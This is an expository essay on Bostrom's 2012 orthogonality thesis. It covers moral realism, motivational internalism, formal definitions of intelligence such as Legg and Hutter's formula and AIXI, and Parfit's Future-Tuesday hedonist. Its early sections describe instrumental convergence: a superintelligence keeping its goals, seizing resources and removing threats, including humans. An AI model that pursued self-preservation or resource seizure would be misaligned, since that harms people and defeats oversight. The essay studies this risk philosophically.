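# Intelligence as instrumental rationality in Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis

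## The 2012 paper and the dispute it entered

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any ultimate goal. A machine could be far cleverer than any human and care only about how many paperclips there are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the thesis in a short 2012 paper, and many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence endangers humanity rely on it or on something close to it. The thesis conflicts with the old and attractive idea that a sufficiently clever mind would work out what is good and then want it. Moral philosophers have argued over that idea since Plato and have developed a good deal of technical vocabulary for it. Bostrom entered this dispute deliberately but dealt with it rather briefly.

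### The paper and its two theses

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) appeared on pages 71 to 85 of the May issue of *Minds and Machines*, a journal for artificial intelligence, philosophy and cognitive science. About a third of the paper is on orthogonality. It was part of a special issue, Müller's *Theory and Philosophy of AI* (2012), whose other papers covered topics such as whether human cognition is systematic and how to build a robot that feels. The issue grew out of PT-AI, a conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011 where Bostrom was an invited speaker.

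For decades, philosophers of AI had mostly asked whether machines can think, or whether a machine could do some particular thing. In the issue's *Introduction* (2012), guest editor Vincent Müller describes these as the classical debates and remarks that technical progress had since let people discuss human-level AI as a real possibility. Bostrom assumes that a very intelligent machine exists and asks what it will want.

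People tend to attribute human motives to things that lack them, for example by saying that the car didn't want to start this morning. Bostrom thinks they make the same mistake about superintelligences, meaning intellects that greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Even two people who seem as different as the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours in the space of all possible minds, with brains that an observer could hardly tell apart. An alien would have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its young, but an artificial mind need not. Its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi forever. Bostrom thinks such goals would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

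Counting sand would be a final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is a means to something else. Bostrom's example is filling in a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to do this for its own sake, but people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with what they care about, such as time with their children. The orthogonality thesis is only about final goals. It is uncontroversial that a clever agent will drop an instrumental goal once it stops being useful.

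Bostrom writes that intelligence and final goals "are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". By this he means that an agent with "more or less" any final goal could "in principle" have "more or less" any level of intelligence. He uses "orthogonal" as it is used in statistics and computer science, where two properties are orthogonal if each can vary independently of the other. The geometric sense, "at right angles", would make for a fairly dull thesis, as John Danaher observes in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012). On a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, every point would represent a possible agent. "In principle" marks this as a claim about logical possibility. "More or less" leaves room for a few exceptions that Bostrom admits, which don't depend on whether the goal is good: a very unintelligent system might lack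 the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

Bostrom pairs this claim with the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental goals, because staying in existence, keeping their present aims and acquiring resources are useful for almost any final goal. He uses the two theses together to warn that a superintelligence that wanted only more digits of pi would often have reason to take all the resources it could get and remove whatever threatened it, including humans.

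Bostrom draws a fairly modest conclusion from the first thesis. He argues that we cannot "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will have the values people associate with wisdom, such as curiosity, benevolence, humility or a taste for simple pleasures. Engineers might be able to build one with these values, but building one without them is also possible and would probably take less effort.

Bostrom gives little positive argument for the thesis beyond observing that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. Danaher, who posted a discussion of the paper in April 2012, before the issue's cover date, reconstructs the argument as follows: if two properties are orthogonal, each can vary without the other; intelligence and final goals are orthogonal; so any level of intelligence can accompany any type of final goal. The first premise is only a definition, so the argument depends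 on the second, and Danaher finds it interesting that Bostrom offers no formal defence of it. Bostrom instead tries to show that the objections to it fail, which makes those objections unusually important.

### A smart enough agent would see what is right

The simplest of them takes one sentence to state. A smart enough agent would discover what is right, and having discovered it would do it. Danaher, who calls this the motivating-belief objection, breaks it into steps, which come down to these:

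1. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, moral beliefs included.
2. An agent with accurate moral beliefs will be motivated to act on them.
3. Accurate moral beliefs forbid some goals.
4. So the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is that something prevents it from having certain final goals.

The idea that greater intelligence makes an agent more moral has some plausibility. Leonard Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024) presents it sympathetically before arguing against the conclusion that a superintelligence must be moral. The reasoning is that, other things being equal, a smarter person reasons better, learns faster and knows more, and it would be strange if morality were the one subject where this made no difference. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals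 of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with the physicist Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. People seem to think about today's machines in the same way. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) describes an unspoken assumption that AI systems will become safer and better aligned as they perform better.

The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because all of those scientists were human. They had parents, colleagues, and ordinary human sympathy and shame, so we can't tell from their record how much was due to intelligence and how much to everything else they shared. If Bostrom is right that human minds form one tight cluster in the space of possible minds, a pattern within that cluster gives little information about the rest of the space.

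The four steps also have a gap, because they conclude only that something is "more likely", which allows exceptions. Bostrom is making a claim about what is possible, so refuting it requires a necessary connection between being intelligent and having decent goals. Philosophers have proposed several such connections, which Dung sorts into two families. In the first, intelligence and the ability to reason morally depend on each other. In the second, there are moral facts, and anyone who recognises them is necessarily motivated by them.

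Plato seems to have held a very strong version of the second view. Connie Rosati describes it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), following a reading by the philosopher J. L. Mackie. The philosopher-kings of the *Republic* can safely hold unchecked power because they know the Form of the Good, and this knowledge alone makes them pursue it and overrides every contrary inclination. A benevolent superintelligence would be much like a philosopher-king. According to Rosati, philosophers today uniformly reject the idea that grasping what morality requires would override every other motive, but many defend weaker versions of the view, which are the ones Bostrom has to deal with.

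### The positions behind the objection

If the clever agent is to discover what is right, there must be moral facts for it to discover. Moral realism is the view that such facts exist and do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), compares the claim that Nigel is obligated to keep a promise with the claim that Nyx is a black cat. A realist takes both at face value. Each purports to report a fact and is true if it gets the fact right. Sayre-McCord's definition is a little weaker than the one above, since only some accounts of realism add that moral facts are independent of human thought. The dispute with Bostrom depends on that addition, because if what is right varied with what each agent wanted, a paperclip maximiser with perfect moral insight would discover that it ought to make paperclips.

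Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right necessarily has some motivation to do it. Externalism denies this. If a diner agrees that eating meat is wrong and then orders the steak without any reluctance, an internalist will say that the diner either hasn't understood the word "wrong" or doesn't mean it. Internalists allow that hunger may outweigh the reluctance, and that depression or weakness of will may suppress it, but they hold that a healthy and sincere person must have some. An externalist will say that the diner knows eating meat is wrong and doesn't care. Externalists accept that most people do care, but they see this as a fact about those people, possibly a deep one, rather than about moral judgment itself.

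Philosophers call someone like the diner, who makes the moral judgment and stays unmoved, an amoralist. Externalists think amoralists are possible, and internalists generally think they are not. Since an externalist can be a moral realist, realism alone does not refute the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligence could know every moral fact and still be an amoralist. An objector who relies on realism must also show that knowing the moral facts guarantees being motivated by them.

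The Humean theory of motivation, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, bears on whether knowledge could ever do that. It holds that beliefs never move an agent to act without some desire. A patient may believe that an antibiotic will cure an infection, but that belief won't lead the patient to take it without a desire to get well. Humeans think moral beliefs work the same way. If two people believe that giving to famine relief is a duty, but one gives to Oxfam and the other feels no inclination to, Humeans would say they want different things. Anti-Humeans answer that the two must differ in some further belief, or that a competing motive has got in the way. In their view, the belief that an act is right can move a person directly or produce the desire that does. Rosati judges that the Humean view is still dominant. Bostrom accepts that it supports the orthogonality thesis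 but denies that the thesis depends on it.

A person can hold both internalism and the Humean theory, because they answer different questions. Internalism is the view that moral judgment is tied to motivation, while the Humean theory is the view that a belief can't motivate anyone without a desire. Someone who accepts both is under pressure to say that a moral judgment expresses a desire or an attitude rather than a belief. But then moral judgments wouldn't report facts, and the superintelligence would have no moral facts to discover. So the objector does best to say that moral judgments are beliefs and that these beliefs, unlike the one about the antibiotic, can motivate people without a separate desire.

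Immanuel Kant reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Robert Johnson and Adam Cureton explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* that Kant considered immoral action irrational because it violates the Categorical Imperative, a principle that binds every rational agent regardless of what the agent desires. The standard illustration is a person who needs money and gets it by promising to repay, with no intention of doing so. Kant's test is to imagine the plan as a law of nature, so that everyone lies whenever lying gets them what they want. Nobody would then trust anyone's word, so there would be no practice of promising, and the false promise could not get the person the money. Kant held that the plan is contrary to reason because it works only if it is not universal. Johnson and Cureton add that, in another version of the principle, the humanity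 of other people properly limits what anyone may do in pursuit of their own ends.

Kant held that the limits on an agent's ends come from reason itself, not from moral truths that exist independently of rational agents, so a Kantian need not be a moral realist in the sense above. If he is right, an agent that respects no such limits is reasoning badly, even if it plans superbly and its plans succeed.

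Kant's is one example of what Bostrom calls a "normatively thicker" concept of rationality. Thick rationality judges an agent's ends as well as the means, so some preferences count as irrational no matter how well the agent pursues them. Somebody who wants a toothache for its own sake, and skilfully gets one by eating sweets and avoiding the toothbrush and the dentist, is instrumentally rational, in the sense of being good at prediction, planning and choosing means to whatever ends one has. On a thick concept of rationality, the desire itself is irrational. R. Jay Wallace and Benjamin Kiesewetter, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, note that many philosophers have found instrumental rationality the least controversial of the norms of practical reason, and trace this attitude to Hume's remark that reason is "the slave of the passions". Most Humeans and Kantians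 also agree that a person's beliefs and intentions ought to be coherent. They disagree about whether a perfectly coherent wish for a toothache can be irrational.

Bostrom replies to the realist and the Kantian largely by definition. By "intelligence" he means something like instrumental rationality, and he adds that the thesis could hold even if there were objective moral facts that moved everyone who fully grasped them. The toothache-seeker and the paperclip maximiser can then be geniuses, whatever else may be wrong with them. Danaher called a reply of this kind "a dubious definitional game". The complaint has some force, because the realist was talking about minds that understand things, while Bostrom's definition covers only skill in choosing means. But Bostrom set out to write about dangerous machines, and a machine that turned its surroundings into paperclips with enormous skill would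 be just as dangerous if it failed a philosopher's test of rationality.

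## What the paper means by intelligence

Bostrom gives two approximate descriptions of what he means by "intelligence", but no formal definition or test. When he introduces the thesis, he writes that the word will correspond "roughly" to "the capacity for instrumental reasoning". Later, after mentioning Derek Parfit's hedonist, who doesn't mind the prospect of pain on future Tuesdays, he says he means something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

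Bostrom's definition of intelligence includes prediction, which one might not expect from the word "instrumental". An agent can't predict well without true beliefs about how the world works. A poisoner, for example, has to know as much about doses as a doctor does. An agent that reasoned flawlessly from false beliefs would keep choosing plans that failed, so it would not be very intelligent by Bostrom's definition. He relies on this later in the paper when he says that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise "the true instrumental reasons for its actions".

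So it is a little too simple to say that intelligence, as Bostrom defines it, is only about means. The objection from moral insight starts from the claim that more intelligent agents have more accurate beliefs, including moral beliefs. Bostrom's definition includes a good part of that claim, so he can't answer the objection by saying that intelligence has nothing to do with truth. He has to say that an agent can be right about many things without being right about morality, or that being right about morality needn't change how the agent acts.

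### Knowledge an agent can do without

Bostrom expects most intelligent agents to want to become more intelligent, since better decisions would help them get whatever they want. But he adds that some kinds of knowledge, and even some kinds of rationality, are useless to some agents.

Bostrom's example is the Dutch book, a set of bets that each look good to the person taking them but together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. A bookie offers two tickets at 55 cents each, one that pays a dollar if it rains and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Each ticket seems worth 60 cents to this person, who buys both for $1.10 and gets back a dollar whatever the weather. Philosophers use such cases to argue that a rational agent's degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability. Bostrom replies that someone who never bets,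 or never meets a clever bookie, loses little by having incoherent beliefs, and that sorting them out takes effort.

He says much the same about information. In the formal models he cites, the value of a piece of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by deciding with it than without it. For a driver choosing between two roads, learning that a bridge has closed may save an hour, but learning what year it opened has no value because it won't affect the choice. In these models information never has negative value, since the agent can always ignore it. Bostrom warns that the models are idealised, because real agents may value knowledge for its own sake or have minds that others can partly read. Learning also takes time and memory, so an agent might prefer to know less. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which attaches itself permanently to a suitable rock and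 then digests part of its own brain.

The sea squirt also shows why Bostrom needs the word "roughly". If intelligence is a capacity for reasoning, the animal has less of it after it eats its brain. But if instrumental rationality means choosing well given what one wants, an agent in the same position could be perfectly rational in giving up some of its intelligence. The two usually go together, but they can diverge when thinking uses a lot of resources.

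More importantly for the dispute with the moral realist, the definition doesn't guarantee that a very intelligent agent knows any particular fact. Such an agent will be good at finding out what it needs to know, but what it bothers to learn depends partly on what it wants. A realist who accepts the definition therefore has to explain why a paperclip maximiser would need moral knowledge, or why it couldn't avoid picking some up along the way.

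Bostrom also concedes, in a parenthesis, that an agent could be extremely intelligent, even superintelligent, "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain". He gives no example, but one could imagine a machine that outdid every human scientist and engineer and was still bad at bargaining. If a philosopher showed that perfect skill in some domain, such as long-term cooperation, required moral understanding, Bostrom could reply that a superintelligence needn't be perfect there. He could use this reply for only a few domains, though, because a superintelligence has to exceed humans in virtually all domains of interest.

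### One model and two goals

Bostrom defines intelligence in words rather than mathematics, though he mentions utility functions elsewhere in the paper. In a footnote, he imagines an expected-utility maximiser that has made the 32 paperclips it wanted but keeps checking them forever in case it has miscounted. "Utility function" and "expected utility" are terms from decision theory, the formal study of choice, and they make his definition easier to examine.

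An agent of this kind has a predictive model, a utility function and a search procedure. The model gives the probability $P(o \mid a)$ that plan $a$ will lead to outcome $o$. The utility function gives a number $U(o)$ for how much the agent wants that outcome. The search goes through the available plans and picks the one with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

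The agent scores each plan by multiplying the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. $P$ represents the agent's beliefs, and $U$ represents what it wants for its own sake. Instrumental goals such as buying wire don't need their own entry in $U$, because they are steps in a plan. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense is then how good the model and the search are, and the final goal is the utility function.

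Suppose a factory can follow one of three plans, each producing different amounts of paperclips and hospital beds. One agent wants as many paperclips as possible, and another wants as many beds as possible. The table shows what each plan would actually produce and what a poor model predicts.

| Plan | Paperclips and beds produced | Poor model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 2 | 5 and 2 |
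| B | 4 and 9 | 4 and 5 |
| C | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |

The figures could be averages. A plan with an even chance of making 4 or 16 paperclips would make 10 on average, so an agent that simply counts paperclips would value it at 10.

If both agents have an accurate model, the paperclip agent picks plan A and gets 10 paperclips, while the bed agent picks plan B and gets 9 beds. They act differently even though they agree about every fact in the table. An agent that wanted as few hospital beds as possible could use the same model and would pick plan A. One that wanted at least five of each product would pick plan C.

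If both agents have the poor model, they underestimate how much the specialised plans can produce. Plan C then seems to offer the most paperclips and the most beds, so both agents choose it. The paperclip agent gets 6 paperclips instead of 10, and the bed agent gets 6 beds instead of 9. The same error makes both agents worse at getting what they want, so it makes sense to call it a failure of intelligence and not a difference in taste. An agent with the accurate model that only looked at plan C would do just as badly, so an agent needs planning as well as prediction.

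In this picture the orthogonality thesis looks obvious, since one can replace $U$ without changing $P$ or the search. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong writes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the picture "encapsulates" the thesis. The thesis would be trivially true of an AI built this way, with its utility function written into the program. But Armstrong points out that many possible agents, including neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans, are not built like this. An observer may be able to summarise such an agent's preferences with a utility function, but the agent may have no separate part that someone could replace. Armstrong therefore tries to argue for the thesis without relying on the picture.

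Even if an agent has a separate utility function, its knowledge will depend partly on its goal. The paperclip agent has a reason to study wire, and the bed agent has a reason to study hospitals, so after a year they would have different models of the world. The example works because it considers a single decision, with the model already in place. Over a lifetime, the two agents can still be equally good at learning, which is all Bostrom's definition requires.

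### Legg and Hutter's formula

The idea of measuring intelligence by success at reaching goals was familiar in computer science before 2012. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter developed its best-known mathematical version. Bostrom doesn't list them in his references, so it isn't clear how much he took from them. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) say that his use of "intelligence" fits theirs. Vincent Müller, a philosopher, also edited the special issue in which Bostrom's paper appeared.

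In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts and looked for what they had in common. They settled on the definition "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Other experts had listed abilities such as reasoning, solving problems and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter think of intelligence as the effect of such abilities, whichever ones an agent has.

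They then had to decide how an agent would find out what its goal was. Building one goal into each agent seemed too restrictive, and explaining the goal in words would work only for agents that understood language. They chose to reward the right behaviour, as people do with animals. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, but an intelligent player who notices that they are biased will change the guess.

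Their measure of an agent's intelligence is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, defined as a rule that gives its next action (or the probability of each possible action) from everything that has happened so far. $E$ is the set of environments, and $\mu$ is one of them. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$.

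$K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with each additional bit of complexity. The symbol $\Sigma$ means adding up the weighted scores over all the environments, and the total, $\Upsilon$, is the agent's universal intelligence.

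Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 bits and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that scored 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one would total about 0.1. A specialist that scored 0 in the simple environment and a perfect 1 in the complex one would total about 0.001. This is how Legg and Hutter can rate IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which was superb at chess but useless at everything else, below a very basic learning program.

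The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter think that preferring 10 is part of being intelligent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The disagreement is about how an agent should form its expectations, and either view is compatible with any goal.

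Legg and Hutter also distinguish intelligence from success on a particular occasion. They imagine a game in which a stranger points to twenty ten-dollar notes, one after another, and asks "Yes or no?" Answering yes wins the note. Any sensible player will be saying yes every time by the thirteenth note, when the stranger plans to shoot anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The formula uses expected rewards over many environments so that it doesn't reward this sort of luck. Similarly, an intelligent agent in the factory example might choose the best plan on the evidence and still fail.

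Legg and Hutter's formula has no symbol for the goal, because the goal is implicit in the rewards, which come from the environment. Their agent always aims to get as much reward as possible, but what it must do to get it changes from one environment to the next. A machine that pursued only paperclips and ignored the reward signal would score low, however good it was at making them. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser has a final goal that doesn't depend on the environment's rewards, so his notion of intelligence can't be exactly theirs.

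Legg and Hutter partly fix this themselves. They concede that a more accurate model would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that assigns rewards based on the state of the environment. They put the goal into the environment because that was simpler. With a separate goal system, one could hold the agent and its surroundings fixed and change what counts as success, which is much closer to what Bostrom has in mind. They also note that an agent with full control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs.

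The philosopher John Searle had argued that a machine might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter answer that understanding matters only as far as it affects performance, and that their formula already measures any such effect. By that standard, grasping a moral truth would make an agent more intelligent only if it helped the agent earn rewards. Bostrom doesn't go that far. He allows that rationality in a fuller sense might require other faculties, but says he isn't talking about those.

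### Fox and Shulman's use of AIXI

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, achieves the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's formula. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weighs each one by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far, and then takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can calculate $K$ in general, but theorists can use it as a precise description of what a perfect learner and planner would do.

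Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, used AIXI as their general model of intelligent behaviour two years before Bostrom's paper. Müller and Cannon quote their description of AIXI as combining "Solomonoff induction with Bayesian decision theory to optimize for unknown reward functions". Solomonoff induction makes predictions by giving simpler hypotheses more weight, and Bayesian decision theory uses the resulting probabilities to choose the action with the best expected result. The reward function is "unknown" because AIXI has to learn from experience what earns rewards.

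AIXI's goal is its reward function, which somebody else supplies. AIXI can learn that making paperclips brings rewards, but it has no procedure for evaluating whether those rewards are worth having. Müller and Cannon agree with Fox and Shulman that systems of this kind cannot revise their reward functions, and they think this is crucial to the orthogonality thesis. Greater intelligence makes such a system better at reaching its objective without changing the objective.

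This is an advantage for defenders of the thesis. Armstrong notes that AIXI and its computable approximations work with any reward signal, and concludes that the thesis seems true in the extreme theoretical case. A critic can answer that AIXI never questions its reward because Hutter designed it to maximise whatever reward it receives. If intelligence includes reflecting on one's own goals, as Müller and Cannon think general intelligence does, then AIXI lacks part of it. The mathematics doesn't settle this disagreement, but it does show that extraordinary skill at prediction and planning is coherent without such reflection, and this is the kind of skill Bostrom was writing about.

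### The exceptions Bostrom allows

Bostrom places "weak constraints" on how freely intelligence and goals can vary. The first is that complicated goals need memory, so a thermostat couldn't aim at a fair distribution of income. Armstrong excludes goals so large that they would cripple any agent. His examples include a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down and one that takes the agent twenty years to consult.

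Storing a goal may not be enough, either. Bostrom suggests that an agent might "have" a set of motivations only if they are integrated with its decision-making, which would take processing power and perhaps intelligence. If an engineer saved a treatise on justice in the thermostat's memory, the thermostat still wouldn't have justice as a goal, because the treatise wouldn't affect when it switched on the heating. To have that goal, it would need some way to tell which actions served justice and choose them for that reason.

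This exception is potentially the most useful one to a critic, because in it Bostrom concedes that wanting something can require some understanding, at least when the goal is complicated. As he states it, though, the exception rules out only simple minds with complicated goals, and so leaves open that a very intelligent mind could have a simple or nasty one. A critic would need to show that some goals can't be integrated with a powerful mind, or can't be integrated stably.

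The other difficulty concerns minds that can modify themselves, such as one that wants to be stupid. Armstrong adds the example of an agent that wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. He says that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and restricts his own version to goals that have a feasible complexity and don't refer to the agent's intelligence. This weakens the thesis only slightly, since it still covers goals such as counting sand, making paperclips and hurting people.

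Self-modification might be a problem for other goals as well. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an artificial general intelligence might rewrite its own utility function to bargain, make promises or resist blackmail more effectively. For example, a paperclip maximiser might want to trade with a rival who can inspect its goals. The rival won't trust it, because it would break any promise if doing so produced one more paperclip. So the maximiser makes keeping promises one of its final goals, and the rival agrees to trade. A less intelligent agent might not have thought of this. Miller and colleagues conclude that intelligence would then influence goals, contrary to the thesis.

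Bostrom had described almost the same case. He thinks agents usually have a reason to preserve their final goals, because they are more likely to achieve those goals if they still have them later. He calls this tendency goal-content integrity. But he lists exceptions, including an agent that makes honouring its commitments a final goal so that others will deal with it. He evidently didn't think this refuted the thesis, and he seems to be right. Miller and colleagues describe how an agent's goals might change over time under pressure from other agents. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and a clever paperclip maximiser that faces no such pressure is still possible. Their argument is a stronger objection to inferring from the thesis that intelligence and goals will be unrelated in the agents that actually come to exist.

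### Why Bostrom chose this definition

Bostrom concentrates on instrumental rationality because he considers it the most relevant concept for working out what different kinds of systems would do. Whether a system's behaviour is prudent or morally justified may be important, but he doesn't want these questions to distract people from systems that fail those standards and are still powerful.

Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. If its designers are competent, it can be expected to pursue the goal they meant to give it. If they make it by copying a human brain in detail, it may inherit some of that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. And because of instrumental convergence, an observer who knows almost nothing about its final goal may still be able to work out some of its instrumental goals. Someone who didn't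 know whether a factory's owner wanted to make paperclips or hospital beds could still guess that the owner would want steel and electricity. Bostrom thinks this last method works better for more intelligent agents, because they are less likely to overlook what would help them. He doesn't claim that the method reveals their exact plans, since a superintelligence might find ways of getting steel that no human would think of.

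Müller and Cannon raise a difficulty for this use of decision theory. The theory describes how a rational agent should choose, and people often choose differently, so it doesn't help much in predicting them. This is true of people, but Bostrom is writing about an agent that chooses far better than they do. In the factory example, an observer can predict that a paperclip agent with an accurate model will choose plan A, but would have to know about the agent's particular mistake to predict plan C. The more competent the agent, the fewer such mistakes the observer has to know about. Bostrom concedes that a superintelligence may lack full instrumental rationality in some domains, which limits this reply, because in those domains an observer would again need to know how the agent goes wrong.

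Bostrom's interest in prediction is a good reason to separate intelligence from moral approval, but it doesn't justify leaving moral insight out of the prediction. If internalists are right that grasping a moral truth moves an agent to act on it, then anyone predicting what a superintelligence will do needs to know whether it will grasp such truths.

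## Parfit's hedonist and the charge of a definitional game

Bostrom's example of an agent that could be brilliant and still want something senseless comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a hedonist who cares greatly about how his future experiences will feel, and equally about all his future days except Tuesdays. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone would. But pain on a future Tuesday never worries him, so he would rather have agony next Tuesday than the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit calls this Future-Tuesday-Indifference.

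In Parfit's illustration, the hedonist chooses a very painful operation on Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday, because he doesn't care about the pain he will feel on Tuesday. He isn't wrong about any of the facts. He knows which operation will hurt more, accepts that he will be the one who suffers, and realises that "Tuesday" is only a conventional name for a day.

Parfit used the case against followers of Hume, who hold that a desire is open to criticism only if it depends on a false belief or some other mistake in reasoning. The hedonist makes no such mistake, but Parfit considered his preference irrational, because a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it to a milder one on another day. He thought the same of a man who gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further out. Both men draw an arbitrary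 line between equally bad suffering. Parfit concluded that a theory of rationality must provide grounds for rejecting some desires before it addresses how to satisfy the rest.

Parfit also considered the reply that nobody who knew the facts and thought clearly would have such a preference. If having the preference counts by definition as not thinking clearly, anyone who gives this reply concedes his point, because they have already decided which desires are irrational. If the reply is a prediction about clear thinkers, he thought it hard to say whether it was true. So he did not claim that a more intelligent hedonist would start to care about pain on future Tuesdays.

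Bostrom's footnote also cites Parfit's later work, which contains an argument that *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (Sobel 2011) calls the Agony Argument. It holds that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, and that theories basing all reasons on what a person wants are false because they can't account for this reason. Sobel accepts that people have such a reason, but this leaves room to dispute whether a desire-based theory can account for it. If Parfit is right, the hedonist ignores a reason he has, but it doesn't follow that he is a poor planner.

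Bostrom doesn't say whether the hedonist is irrational, only that he is "not necessarily unintelligent", since he could have "impeccable instrumental rationality" and still lack some sensitivity to reasons that full rationality requires. This is why Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis in terms of intelligence and not rationality. He and Parfit don't really disagree here. Parfit's argument works only if the hedonist has sound beliefs and chooses his means well, because Hume's followers can also criticise bad planning.

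But the hedonist changes his mind every Tuesday, which looks like a serious handicap for a planner.

### An operation on Tuesday

Suppose a clinic has booked the hedonist for an operation on Wednesday that will cause 1 unit of pain. On Monday it offers him a slot on Tuesday, when it has no anaesthetist and the operation would cause 100 units. Changing the date requires a new blood test, which causes half a unit of pain on the day he makes the change. On Monday he gives full weight to pain on Monday and Wednesday and no weight to pain on Tuesday.

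| What he does | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Total pain | Pain that matters to him on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the Wednesday date | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves to Tuesday and goes ahead | 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 100.5 | 0.5 |
| Moves to Tuesday, then back | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

On Monday, he counts only 0.5 units of pain for having the operation on Tuesday, so he moves it. When he wakes up on Tuesday, he cares about that day's pain again. Going ahead would now mean 100 units of pain, while another blood test and an operation on Wednesday would mean 1.5, so he moves it back. He suffers 2 units in total, but would have suffered only 1 if he had done nothing. He has also done worse by the standard he used on Monday, which ignores Tuesday's blood test but still counts 1.5 units.

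The loss could be much larger. On Tuesday he would accept any blood test that caused less than 99 units of pain, so a malicious clinic could make him suffer almost as much as the Tuesday operation would have, and then operate on Wednesday anyway. It could do the same the following week. The two exchanges work like a Dutch book spread over time.

Economists call preferences like his time-inconsistent, and milder cases are familiar. Parfit (1984) describes deciding to tear a plaster off his leg in five minutes' time, to get it over with, and then changing his mind when the moment comes. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give a numerical example in which an agent divides the value of a payment by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On Monday, the agent values $16 paid on Tuesday at $8 and $30 paid on Wednesday at $10, so it wants to wait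 for the larger sum. On Tuesday, it values the $16 at $16 because the money is available immediately, and the $30 at $15 because it is still a day away, so it takes the $16.

Miller and Yampolskiy point out that such an agent isn't irrational as economists define the word. At any moment it can rank all its options without contradiction, and it chooses the one it ranks highest. They compare its disagreement with its later self to a disagreement between two people, which doesn't show that either person is irrational.

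Whether the agent foresees the disagreement matters more for Bostrom. A sophisticated agent knows that it won't stick to its plans, but the hedonist who moved his operation twice was naive and expected to stick to his. Since Bostrom counts prediction as part of intelligence, a very intelligent hedonist ought to do better.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) suggest how in *Time Consistent Discounting*. An agent that knows its preferences will change can treat its future selves as opponents in a game, predict what they will do, and reason backwards to its best move now. On Monday the hedonist can predict that he would cancel a Tuesday operation when the day came, so his only real options are to leave the date alone, for a loss of 1, or to move it twice, for a loss of 1.5. He leaves it alone. He still doesn't care about Tuesday's pain, and would choose the Tuesday operation if he could be sure of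 going through with it, even though an observer would take him for a normal person who dislikes pain every day.

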